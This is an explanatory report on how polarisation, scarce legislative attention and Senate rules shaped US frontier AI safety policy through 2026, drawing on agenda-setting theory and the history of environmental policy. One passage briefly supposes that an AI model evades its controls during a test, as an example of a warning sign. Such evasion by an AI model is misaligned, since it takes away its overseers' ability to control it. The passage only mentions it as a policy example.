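# Political polarisation and AI governance: how government priorities decide whether AI safety gets policy attention

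## Background: how AI safety reaches, or fails to reach, a government's agenda

AI safety policy is what governments do to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, accidents or people losing control of a system. Most of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A government can work seriously on only a few problems at once, and political scientists call these the policy agenda. Whether AI safety is on the agenda depends on who governs, what other problems are pressing and how far the parties disagree. Members of the US House of Representatives founded a caucus on AI, an informal group of interested legislators, in 2017. By early December 2026, Congress had three substantial bills on frontier AI before it and had passed none.

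### What AI safety policy asks for

The lightest form of AI oversight is for a government only to collect information. A bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make large developers publish a safety framework, including whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Testing is a heavier form because someone has to run the tests. Under an order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, companies may submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

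The strictest forms of regulation are binding standards, licences and the power to stop a release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three bills pending in December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before any advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government-written standards. The revised FRONTIER Act, Trahan's successor to her bill with Obernolte, sets no binding federal safety standards. Safety advocates regard binding rules as the minimum. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations signed a letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory standards and compulsory independent audits.

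All of this takes leaders' time, hours of legislative debate, money and staff, which every other policy also needs. More interventionist tools need more of these resources. A government that only receives published frameworks can manage with a small office, but one that stations evaluators inside companies has to compete with those companies to hire people who understand frontier models. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent verification organisations for testing, which would move part of the staffing problem outside government but not solve it.

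### Polarisation and salience

Polarisation means a wide and growing gap between the parties' positions. The gap can be between politicians ("elite" polarisation) or between voters ("mass" polarisation), and one can exist without much of the other. AI seems to divide politicians more than voters. Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills on AI, and found nearly 70 percent of the Republicans generally positive toward AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats generally critical. Voters are less divided by party, and most Republicans and most Democrats oppose data centers in their own area.

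Mathur acknowledges that the sorting is rough. About a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" group after she asked members whether they agreed with their placement. A member could also count as positive for wanting faster permits for AI infrastructure, which has little to do with safety. The figures therefore measure a party divide over AI in general, and the divide over safety rules may be wider or narrower.

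Two parties that disagree about licensing can still bargain over it. But where supporters of each party distrust the other side as people, which political scientists call affective polarisation, a proposal can lose votes because of who backs it. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society gave NOTUS a similar account. He argued that technology companies have attached themselves so visibly to the Trump administration that they make easy enemies for Democrats who want to oppose everything it does. None of this was inevitable for AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, found broad support across party lines for early AI policy in the American states, when neither party had yet settled on a position.

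Salience is the weight people give an issue compared with others, whichever side they take on it. A voter might tell a pollster that the government should test AI models before release, then choose a candidate based on the price of food and fuel. The poll would record support for AI rules, but the candidate would lose few votes by ignoring AI. The midterm elections of November 2026 looked much like this. Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert (2026), in *Democrats win US Senate, ending Republican dominance by harnessing voters' frustration*, attributed the result to high prices, the war in Iran and worries about corruption. According to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, AI was rarely the headline issue in campaigns.

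Low salience can also help. When few voters follow an issue, politicians have less reason to fight over it in public, so a small group of interested legislators may find it easier to strike a deal. But if the deal needs time on a crowded legislative schedule, low salience makes that time harder to get.

### Inattention, deadlock and rejection

A country may lack a binding AI safety law because nobody has taken up the problem (inattention), because those who have taken it up cannot agree (deadlock), or because the government considered a policy and decided against it (rejection). All three happened in American politics in 2026.

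The inattention was clearest among Senate Republicans. Several senators told Roll Call that the party's weekly policy lunch on 15 September did not cover AI regulation in any depth, while the AI industry itself was issuing public warnings. John Barrasso, the party's second-ranking senator, saw no proposal ready for a vote and cited the short calendar and other priorities.

Preemption, the overriding of state laws by a national law on the same subject, contributed a good deal to the deadlock. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described Obernolte and Trahan's June proposal, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. That clause put off some safety advocates and Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption wherever the federal standard was too weak. People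 on both sides wanted a federal law but disagreed about what the states should give up for it.

In 2026 the White House paid close attention to AI but rejected binding rules. In May Trump postponed signing an AI order because he feared it could dull America's technological edge (Fortune, 2026). Less than two weeks later he signed the voluntary version. In September he called the alarm about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could police themselves. At the end of that month, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

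Inattention, deadlock and rejection leave different traces. Inattention shows up as a shortage of speeches, hearings and bills. A deadlocked legislature produces many bills but few votes. A rejection is usually an identifiable act with a date, such as a veto or a revoked order. The three also call for different remedies. A frightening accident can end inattention, but legislators still have to agree on which bill to pass. After AI incidents in the summer of 2026, members of Congress quickly voiced concern, but neither party had a plan that its members agreed on.

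In practice the categories are hard to tell apart, because leaders control the schedule and seldom have to explain it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. The count alone doesn't show whether leaders were busy or disliked the bills.

### How American institutions handle a proposal

The quickest way for AI safety to reach the US government's agenda is through the president, who can issue executive orders. These are written instructions to federal agencies that need no vote in Congress and that a successor can revoke with a signature. President Joe Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share information with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (NOTUS). A successor could undo Trump's own measures just as easily. They include the June order,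 a further order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and a new federal body that Trump announced in early October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). By December this Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Congress could hardly have acted that fast, but the next president could drop the requirement just as quickly.

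Congress funds most agencies through annual appropriations for a fiscal year that begins on 1 October. When it misses that date, it usually passes stopgap bills that keep spending near the previous level. An office can therefore exist in law but have little money to spend. This matters for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

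A bill normally starts in a committee. In a session called markup, members go through the text, vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee, and those that do still need a party leader to schedule a vote.

Every bill also has a deadline, because each Congress lasts two years and unfinished bills expire when it ends. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar got an AI bill through committee in the Congress that ended in January 2025, and in September 2026 they were still working on its successor. Outgoing members can still vote in the lame-duck session, which runs from the November election to early January. Democrats won the Senate on 3 November 2026 (PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026), but Republicans kept control of its schedule until January.

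### The 60-vote threshold

Unlike the House, the Senate lets its members debate most questions for as long as they like, and a simple majority cannot cut them off. Using this freedom to prevent a vote is called a filibuster. Since 1917, senators have been able to end a filibuster through a vote called cloture, which at first required two-thirds of those voting. The Senate lowered the requirement for legislation in 1975, according to Brookings. Cloture on legislation now takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 of 100.

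For a majority of 53 seats, which the Republicans held in 2025 and 2026, the sum is short:

- votes needed: 3/5 × 100 = 60
- votes from the other side: 60 − 53 = 7

Seven is enough only if all 53 turn up and vote together. If two defect, the majority needs nine. The rule counts all senators, not only those present, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

Even when cloture succeeds, it can take days of Senate time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, sixteen senators must sign a motion, the vote usually comes on the second day of session after that, and up to 30 more hours of consideration may follow. Most bills go through this twice, once on the motion to take up the bill and once on the bill itself, so a determined minority can use up 60 hours of floor time plus the waiting days. A majority leader who expects a filibuster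 may prefer to call up something quicker, in which case outsiders cannot tell whether the bill was deadlocked or ignored.

The Democratic Senate majority that takes office in January 2027 has 56 seats and needs four Republican votes for cloture (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). Qualifying tax and spending measures can avoid that threshold through reconciliation, but a requirement to test AI models would not ordinarily qualify. Overriding a presidential veto is harder because it takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives at full attendance. With a projected 259 House seats, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects veto threats to push AI bills toward light regulation. The political scientist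 Sarah Binder told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republican senators might well attract a dozen, because so few senators sit near the center.

### Federal timeline, 2017 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | House AI Caucus founded | Jacobson and colleagues |
| 2019 | Senate AI Caucus founded | Jacobson and colleagues |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | NOTUS |
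| December 2024 | Report of the bipartisan House AI task force | NOTUS |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | NOTUS |
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Jacobson and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Senate rejects a ten-year block on state AI laws | NOTUS |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on voluntary testing before release | Michigan Public |
| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Roll Call |
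| 29 September 2026 | "Super intelligence" order and industry accord | Robles |
| Early October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force announced | CBS News |
| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections | PBS News |
| 4 December 2026 | Three frontier AI bills pending in Congress | Hashim and colleagues |

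## Theory: why attention is scarce and how issues become partisan

Party leaders have to decide that AI deserves legislative time before an AI bill can face a filibuster. Political scientists have studied such decisions for half a century, mostly through older issues such as crime, energy and pollution. Under all their main theories, governments do not take up problems in order of seriousness. The theories differ on what brings a problem to governments' attention and how long it stays there.

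### Plenty of information, little attention

Governments seldom lack warnings. Interest groups, think tanks and agencies all have reason to supply information, because a group that keeps quiet leaves its rivals to fill the gap. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, therefore treat attention as the scarce good. In their model, a policymaker judges the state of the world by combining many indicators into a rough index:

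index = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₖIₖ

Each I is an indicator, such as a crime rate or a safety test result, and each w is the weight the policymaker gives it. A policymaker with unlimited attention would weight every indicator by its relevance and reliability, and would adjust policy slightly whenever the index moved. Real policymakers put most of the weight on a few indicators and neglect the rest until an event forces them to pay attention. For example, American officials had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

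The model implies that AI safety policy will not grow steadily as evidence of danger accumulates. CAISI could report worrying test results for years and get little response, and then a single vivid incident could prompt a large response even if experts learned nothing new from it.

Jones and Baumgartner checked the model against federal budgets. Suppose officials only ever make small adjustments:

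spending this year = spending last year + a small random change

Over many programs and years, those changes would form a bell curve. Steady growth would move the center of the curve without altering its shape. Compared with a bell curve, actual changes in US budget authority from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation, include too many near zero, too few moderate ones and too many enormous ones. Other researchers found the same shape in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and Texas school district spending.

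Wars and recessions also cause sudden budget changes, so the shape alone does not prove that attention caused the jumps. Jones and Baumgartner answer that the sum of many separate influences tends toward a bell curve, even when the individual influences do not follow one. Officials who weighed a wide range of indicators fairly evenly would therefore produce something close to a bell curve despite these shocks.

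### Punctuated equilibrium

In politics, "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from biology, means that a policy stays stable for a long time and then changes quickly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) traces this pattern to a difference in how many issues can be handled at once. Communities of officials, legislators, lobbyists and experts can deal with thousands of issues at the same time, each in its own policy subsystem, while Congress as a whole and the president can deal with only a few.

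Change inside a subsystem is usually slow. When one interest dominates, the subsystem becomes a "policy monopoly", which normally depends on a simple, favorable image of the policy. American nuclear power had such a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents associated nuclear power with danger and environmental damage. When a monopoly collapses, newcomers demand a role in making policy, their success attracts others, and a small initial change can grow into a large one.

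Crime policy went through a burst of this kind. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues cannot say which trend came first, because each reinforced the others.

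For AI safety, the theory predicts years of small steps by committees, CAISI and the companies, then perhaps one burst of activity that produces most of the lasting law. New institutions tend to outlive the attention that created them, so much would depend on which bill was ready at that moment. The burst could also weaken oversight, because waves of enthusiasm, like waves of criticism, can upset old arrangements. A surge of interest in AI as a source of national wealth might remove testing rules. Meanwhile, campaigners who fail in Washington may succeed in the states, because American government offers many places to press a case.

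Baumgartner and colleagues concede that the theory cannot predict when a particular issue will shift, so it is consistent with both ten years of little change and a sudden AI law. In a companion essay, Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson make a more specific claim. They ranked government activities by "institutional friction", meaning how hard the rules make it to act, and expected the activities with less friction to reflect public priorities more clearly. If they are right, public worry about AI should lead to hearings well before it leads to statutes, which have to get through committees and can be blocked by a filibuster or a veto.

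### How public interest fades

Anthony Downs, an economist, thought that most domestic problems hold the public's interest only briefly. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. The problem exists and some experts worry about it, but the public has not noticed.
2. The public discovers it with alarm, and is confident that society can solve it.
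3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and who would have to pay.
4. Interest declines as people grow discouraged or bored, or turn to something newer.
5. The problem enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals, although agencies and programs set up earlier may carry on.

If AI safety follows the cycle, support for strict rules will weaken once their downsides become visible, such as delayed products or a smaller lead over China. Advocates therefore have a reason to seek a permanent office or budget early, while alarm is high. But AI may not follow the whole cycle, because new models and incidents keep arriving, and each can renew public interest before it fades.

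Downs also treated each issue largely on its own. Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011) point out in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government* that this leaves out competition between issues. For example, public interest in AI might hold steady while officials drop the subject because a war has started.

### Crowding out: a worked example

A hypothetical Congress has 100 committee days a year and spends 20 on defense, 4 on AI and 76 on everything else. If a war raises defense to 35 days, all other subjects, including AI, must share 65 days instead of 80. The number of days AI gets then depends on how leaders divide the 15-day cut.

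| Situation | Defense | AI | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 20 | 4 | 76 |
| All other issues lose in proportion | 35 | 4 × 65/80 = 3.25 | 61.75 |
| The lowest priority loses first | 35 | 0 | 65 |

Under proportional cuts, AI loses three-quarters of a day. If AI ranks last, it loses all four of its days, and the other issues lose only 11 in total.

AI could also gain from the war if its advocates recast it as a defense matter. Suppose AI lost all 4 of its own days, but the defense committees spent 5 of their 35 on AI-assisted cyberattacks and military AI. AI would then have one more day than before. But those hearings might mostly be about how to deploy AI faster, leaving less time for preventing accidents than before, even though a count of hearings with "AI" in the title would show an increase.

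Real committees are less constrained than this because several can meet on the same day, so a war need not take any time from the Commerce Committee. Floor time and party leaders' attention are much harder to expand, so crowding out should be most severe there.

The best comparative evidence comes from speeches. Jennings and colleagues coded the annual policy statements of governments in Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, most of them from the 1940s or 1950s to the mid-2000s. They measured how widely each speech spread its attention, using a statistic called entropy:

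H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the speech on topic i, and H is higher when the shares are more even. National averages of H ranged from about 1.8 in France to 2.4 in the Netherlands. H was lower when governments gave more attention to the economy, defense, foreign affairs or their own operations. Giving half a speech to foreign affairs was associated with a drop of about 0.52. Governments talked more about health, education, the environment, and science and technology when the agenda was broad. The agenda was about as broad under left-wing governments as under right-wing ones.

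AI safety would normally fall under science and technology, which a government can postpone. The finding suggests that a war or a recession affects how much attention is available for AI more than a change of party does, although the party in office may still decide which topics get that attention. Part of the result is arithmetic, because H tends to fall whenever an already large topic grows. The study is therefore better evidence that core issues concentrate the agenda than that leaders dropped any particular topic.

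*Clustered Policy Attention and Punctuated Equilibrium* (DeGolia, 2014) covers laws as well as attention. In years when defense and international affairs took up a larger share of congressional hearings, environmental and health laws each made up a smaller share of new statutes (correlations of −0.50 and −0.43). The correlation for science and technology laws was only −0.20, too weak to rule out chance. These are simple correlations between shares that must add up to 100 percent, so some negative correlation is automatic.

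Attention to one issue can also spill over to related ones. DeGolia found that hearings on energy were associated with more environmental legislation (0.49), and noted that Congress debated mental health as well as gun control after the Sandy Hook school shooting. A cybersecurity scare might similarly draw attention to AI safety.

### Policy windows and focusing events

An issue can have officials' attention and still produce no law. The political scientist John Kingdon explained this in the 1980s with three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration and the public mood. When the three meet, a policy window opens, and advocates can present their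 existing proposals as solutions to a current problem. Windows close quickly, because attention shifts to other issues or the people in office change.

By this account, the United States had two of the three streams in late 2026. AI incidents provided the problem and the three frontier AI bills provided the proposals, but the president opposed binding rules. The Democratic Senate majority arriving in January 2027 only partly changes the political stream, because the same president can still veto a bill. Kingdon's theory predicts that drafting done now will matter later, even if no bill passes in the next two years.

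The streams explain change better than stability. With so many problems, proposals and political shifts in motion, policy windows should open often, yet many policies hardly change for decades. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) presents policy monopolies as one explanation, since whoever controls both the definition of an issue and access to the institutions that handle it can keep windows shut.

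A disaster may open a policy window. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden and relatively rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of worse to come. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 caused visible damage, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less tangible effects, came when nuclear politics was already highly polarised, and led to less concrete change.

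Many warning signs from AI resemble Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez. A model that evades its controls during a test may alarm experts without injuring anyone or leaving anything to photograph. An AI-assisted attack that shut down hospitals would be closer to the Exxon Valdez. The nuclear case also suggests that an accident will do less to advance legislation if the parties have already taken opposite sides, which makes the years before a disaster important.

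People can disagree about the cause of even a terrible event. Birkland (2018) thought that Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event was too broad, and urged caution about the claim that events reduce ambiguity and so speed up the right policy. After an AI accident, one side could blame the developer for weak safeguards while the other blamed a criminal user, and each would then propose a different law. Events also work differently across policy fields, according to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, so evidence from oil spills applies only loosely to AI.

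### How an issue becomes partisan

New issues often start out nonpartisan, as AI did in the states. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff identify four triggers that can later divide the parties. One way an issue can become partisan is through issue ownership, the public's habit of trusting one party more on a given subject. If voters came to trust Democrats more on AI safety, Democrats would gain by talking about it, and Republicans would do better to talk about AI and jobs, or about China.

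Party cues spread the division to voters. Few people have studied the licensing of frontier models, so many take their position from a leader they trust. When Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax", Republican voters learned his view without reading a bill. Researchers can isolate this effect in experiments by putting different party labels on the same policy.

Alliances and donors then make the division hard to reverse. A movement works with the politicians who welcome it, and the public begins to associate it with those politicians' other causes. An industry facing costly rules donates to politicians who oppose them, which gives those politicians a financial reason to hold their position. A legislator who later changes sides risks losing donors and allies.

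Party leaders have their own reasons to encourage division. Parties hold together best on issues that fit a left–right scale, and *The Politics of Partisan Issue Attention* (Hughes, 2015) observes that leaders tend to steer the congressional agenda toward subjects that set them apart from the opposition. An AI bill that splits both parties gives a majority leader little to campaign on. Partisanship might therefore get an issue more time in Congress while making it harder to gather 60 votes in the Senate.

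### The case of American environmental policy

Jeffrey Heninger's report *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (2024) examines how the issue became partisan. It was written for AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, and draws on a long-running survey that asked Americans whether the country spent too little on the environment. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say yes. The gap closed during the 1980s, and by 1990 more than 70 percent of each party wanted more spending. Over the next two decades, Democratic support stayed roughly level while Republican support fell sharply. The party gap also grew on a separate Gallup question about whether global warming would seriously threaten people's own way of life, from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

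A general dislike of regulation does not easily explain this history. Ronald Reagan wanted smaller government, but he praised the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. Other countries did not divide in the same way. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, seven had no significant left–right gap in people's willingness to alter how they lived to limit climate change. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other. France and South Korea had strong party conflict in general but very little over the environment.

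Heninger attributes the partisan divide over climate to choices of allies. Climate scientists and environmentalists worked closely with Democrats, especially Al Gore, and neglected Republicans who were still receptive, according to the report's summary in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to resist climate policy, and found partners in conservative think tanks. Those think tanks published little climate scepticism before 1996, which Heninger takes as a sign that the alliance was not yet fixed.

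Two poorly designed proposals then gave opponents something to attack. The Clinton administration's 1993 energy tax covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit little carbon, while exempting favored industries. It failed, and Republicans won the House the next year, partly by campaigning against it. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not poor ones, but the administration still signed the Kyoto Protocol, which did exactly that. Surveys before and after the Kyoto debate found no change in overall support for action, but strong Democrats had moved toward the administration's policy and strong Republicans away from it, as the theory of party cues would predict.

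Heninger measured the effect on lawmaking by counting major environmental statutes and amendments since 1945. They were concentrated in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s and became much rarer after the parties divided. The Senate ratified four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, but it never ratified four of those that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. In place of new laws and treaties, presidents adopted measures that their successors reversed. For example, the United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left it under Trump and rejoined under Biden.

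The statute count is weaker evidence for the argument than the polls are. Congress had passed the basic laws on air, water and waste by 1990, so later Congresses had fewer gaps to fill. Party conflict also grew on most other subjects over the same period, and a count of environmental laws alone cannot separate conflict over the environment from that general trend.

In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger compares AI safety to environmentalism in the 1960s, a young cause about which most people are undecided. The main advice is to build alliances in both parties and keep building them after a partisan divide appears. Heninger also advises activists to avoid flawed bills and unrelated controversies, but warns that one historical case can mislead.

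### Objections to the environmental comparison

Critics have questioned both the history and its use for AI. One complaint is that Heninger reaches the conclusion by elimination, rejecting several other explanations until only the choice of allies remains. The report discusses Gore and Clinton at length but offers little evidence of what environmental organisations did or could have done differently. Evidence that some Republicans were open to climate policy in 1990 does not show that a closer alliance with them would have survived the decade.

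A rival explanation is that climate policy became partisan because it threatened the profits of the powerful fossil fuel industry. Serious climate policy began to pose that threat in the early 1990s, just as the parties split. If that conflict made a partisan fight unavoidable, more Republican allies would only have delayed it. Critics also say the report neglects the wider growth of distrust toward scientists and academics on the American right. Heninger could reply that fossil fuel companies exist in other countries where climate policy did not become partisan, though American campaign finance and the two-party system may make the United States a special case.

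If alliances drive polarisation, AI safety advocates can prevent it by courting both parties. If industry interests drive it, the parties may divide over AI as soon as a bill threatens to cost developers serious money, whichever party sponsors it. In that case, the parties' response to weak transparency bills would be a poor guide to how they will treat licensing.

Other critics doubt that polarisation was the main obstacle to climate action. Most governments accept that action is needed, and practical difficulties have slowed progress even in countries where the parties agree. Cheaper clean technology has also allowed some progress without political agreement, and AI safety may have no equivalent. If safe systems remain slower or more expensive to build than unsafe ones, developers will have a reason to resist safety requirements, and political agreement will matter more than it did for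 climate.

Party conflict may even help an issue get noticed. Hughes used software to sort by subject more than 43,000 one-minute speeches from the House floor between 1989 and 2012. When the minority party shifted its focus to an issue, the majority responded by changing how much it talked about that issue. A party out of power can therefore force a subject into debate even though it controls neither committees nor the schedule. As Hughes acknowledges, speeches take little effort, and responding to an opponent is much easier than passing a law. But Hughes's case study of offshore drilling found that party attention combined with economic conditions, public opinion and focusing events to bring about significant policy change.

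Heninger's evidence on attention suggests the opposite. Mentions of acid rain, deforestation and the ozone layer in books peaked in the early 1990s and fell as partisanship grew. The two findings are compatible if party conflict causes short bursts of debate without sustaining public interest, but neither study tested this directly.

### Testable predictions

- **Crowding out:** during a war or recession, AI's share of floor time and presidential speeches should fall by more than its share of committee hearings. Equal falls would count against the idea that leaders' time is the bottleneck.
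- **Recasting:** if AI becomes mainly a defense subject, total attention to it should hold up while attention to accidents and loss of control declines.
- **Friction:** after public concern rises, hearings should increase first and statutes last, if at all.
- **Punctuation:** funding for AI oversight should barely move in most years and occasionally jump or collapse. Steady moderate growth would fit incremental budgeting better.
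- **Focusing events:** an AI accident with visible victims should lead to a law more often where a draft bill already exists and the parties have not yet taken sides.
- **Alliances or interests:** if alliances cause polarisation, equally strict bills should divide legislators less when they have sponsors from both parties. If industry interests cause it, the divide should widen with the cost to developers, whoever the sponsors are.
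- **Party competition:** when the minority party talks more about AI, the majority should soon do the same, with no guarantee that legislation follows.

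## Records of political speech: how much attention AI gets and whether other issues displace it

Several of these predictions concern what politicians talk about, which researchers can count. Speeches, hearings, bills and social media posts are dated, so counts can show whether attention to AI rose or fell around a war, a government shutdown or an election. One weakness of these counts is that a legislature can discuss AI for years without passing a law. A more important weakness for AI safety is that most counts cover AI in general, grouping the risk of losing control of a system with jobs, copyright, data centers and competition with China.

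### AI in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 for *Meeting the Coming Wave*. They chose countries whose official records identify each speech and speaker, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and Kenya, so the sample does not represent all legislatures.

The researchers first searched for speeches using lists of AI and automation terms in many languages. This produced 19,411 speeches, deliberately including doubtful cases. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified each one, and the researchers kept the 5,317 that linked AI to work, for example to jobs, wages, skills or the monitoring of employees. The model received the text but not the speaker's party. Its classifications of relevance matched a human coder's on 97.8 percent of 538 speeches, and on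 85.8 percent of another 190 chosen to be difficult.

The first step picked out 1.06 percent of speeches in 2023 and 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. The part of this AI debate that concerned work grew from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Multiplying the two gives the share of all speeches that dealt with AI and work:

- 2023: 1.06% × 0.180 ≈ 0.19%
- 2026: 1.70% × 0.338 ≈ 0.57%

The subject's share of speeches tripled in about three years, but only to one in 175. Even the 1.70 percent for AI as a whole is probably too high, because the first step included false matches.

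Chueri and Törnberg then sorted what speakers wanted governments to do:

| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling and investing | support for firms, infrastructure, public AI strategy | 55.2% |
| Regulating and restricting | workplace safeguards, limits on surveillance, moratoria | 21.8% |
| Training | reskilling, AI literacy | 20.6% |
| Compensating | unemployment insurance, basic income | 2.3% |

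Parties of every type talked about AI and work about equally often, but disagreed about whether AI was a threat or an opportunity. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to workers. Among those from liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right, 80 to 86 percent described it as an opportunity and about a third as a threat, with some describing it as both. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity at similar rates, but leaned toward enabling AI rather than regulating it. Greens mentioned threat more often than opportunity, and were evenly split between regulating and enabling AI. The radical right's enthusiasm is surprising, because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support such parties.

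Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to favor investment, while opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation. This gap remained after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology, country and year, though it was smaller than the gap between ideologies. It may exist because ministers answer for economic growth and run public services that might use AI. The comparison does not isolate the effect of taking office, so it cannot show that a party drops its worries about AI once it wins power.

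All of these party differences concern work, not safety. A speech about a model escaping its developer's control would have been among the 19,411, but it would have been among the 5,317 only if the speaker connected it to jobs or workplaces. The regulating category also has little to do with frontier AI, since its largest topic, at 36.1 percent, was protection for copyright, creative work and the media. Parties could divide differently on safety. For example, a conservative who wants firms to adopt AI quickly could also want strict controls on models that help people build weapons.

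### Does Congress follow the public?

Counts of speech can also show who raises an issue first. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied the early years of American AI policy, from 2017 to 2019. The data were 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keywords to identify which tweets and articles discussed innovation, ethics or international competition.

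Two series that both rise over time will look related even if neither affects the other. Schiff therefore modeled each weekly series' trend and past values, then tested whether Congress tweeted unusually often about AI in the weeks when the public did. The table shows the change in Congress's weekly tweets when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a typical swing. The last column is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if none existed.

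| Subject | Usual weekly tweets by Congress | Extra tweets | Change | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a similar increase in Congress's tweeting was associated with only 2.4 percent more public tweets. A second model used each week's figures for the public, Congress and the newspaper together to predict the next two weeks. The pattern was the same, and public attention accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

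Schiff concluded that the public led Congress on AI generally and on innovation, but not on ethics. The evidence that ethics differs is thin. Congress sent only about two ethics tweets a week, so a real effect would have been hard to detect, and a rough calculation from the published probabilities suggests that chance could explain the difference between the ethics and innovation results. People who write #AI on Twitter are also unrepresentative of the public, and many of them probably work in technology. Only about 5 percent of their tweets touched on ethics.

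Ethics rose from almost none of Congress's tweets about AI at the start of 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while its share of the public's AI tweets grew only from 5 or 6 percent to 8. Journalists, experts and campaigners may have influenced Congress more than the general public did. "Ethics" covered bias, transparency and human rights as well as safety, so these figures don't separately measure concern about dangerous models.

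Polarisation depends partly on which members of the public legislators listen to. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (*Who Leads?*, 2019) sorted tweets by members of Congress in 2013 and 2014 into 100 topics and compared them with tweets from several groups of citizens. Legislators followed the public more than they led it, but they responded mainly to their own party's supporters and very little to the general public. Schiff did not separate the public by party, but if the pattern Barberá and colleagues found holds for AI, a rise in concern among Democratic voters alone would mostly change what Democrats in Congress talk about.

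### What federal strategies counted as a problem

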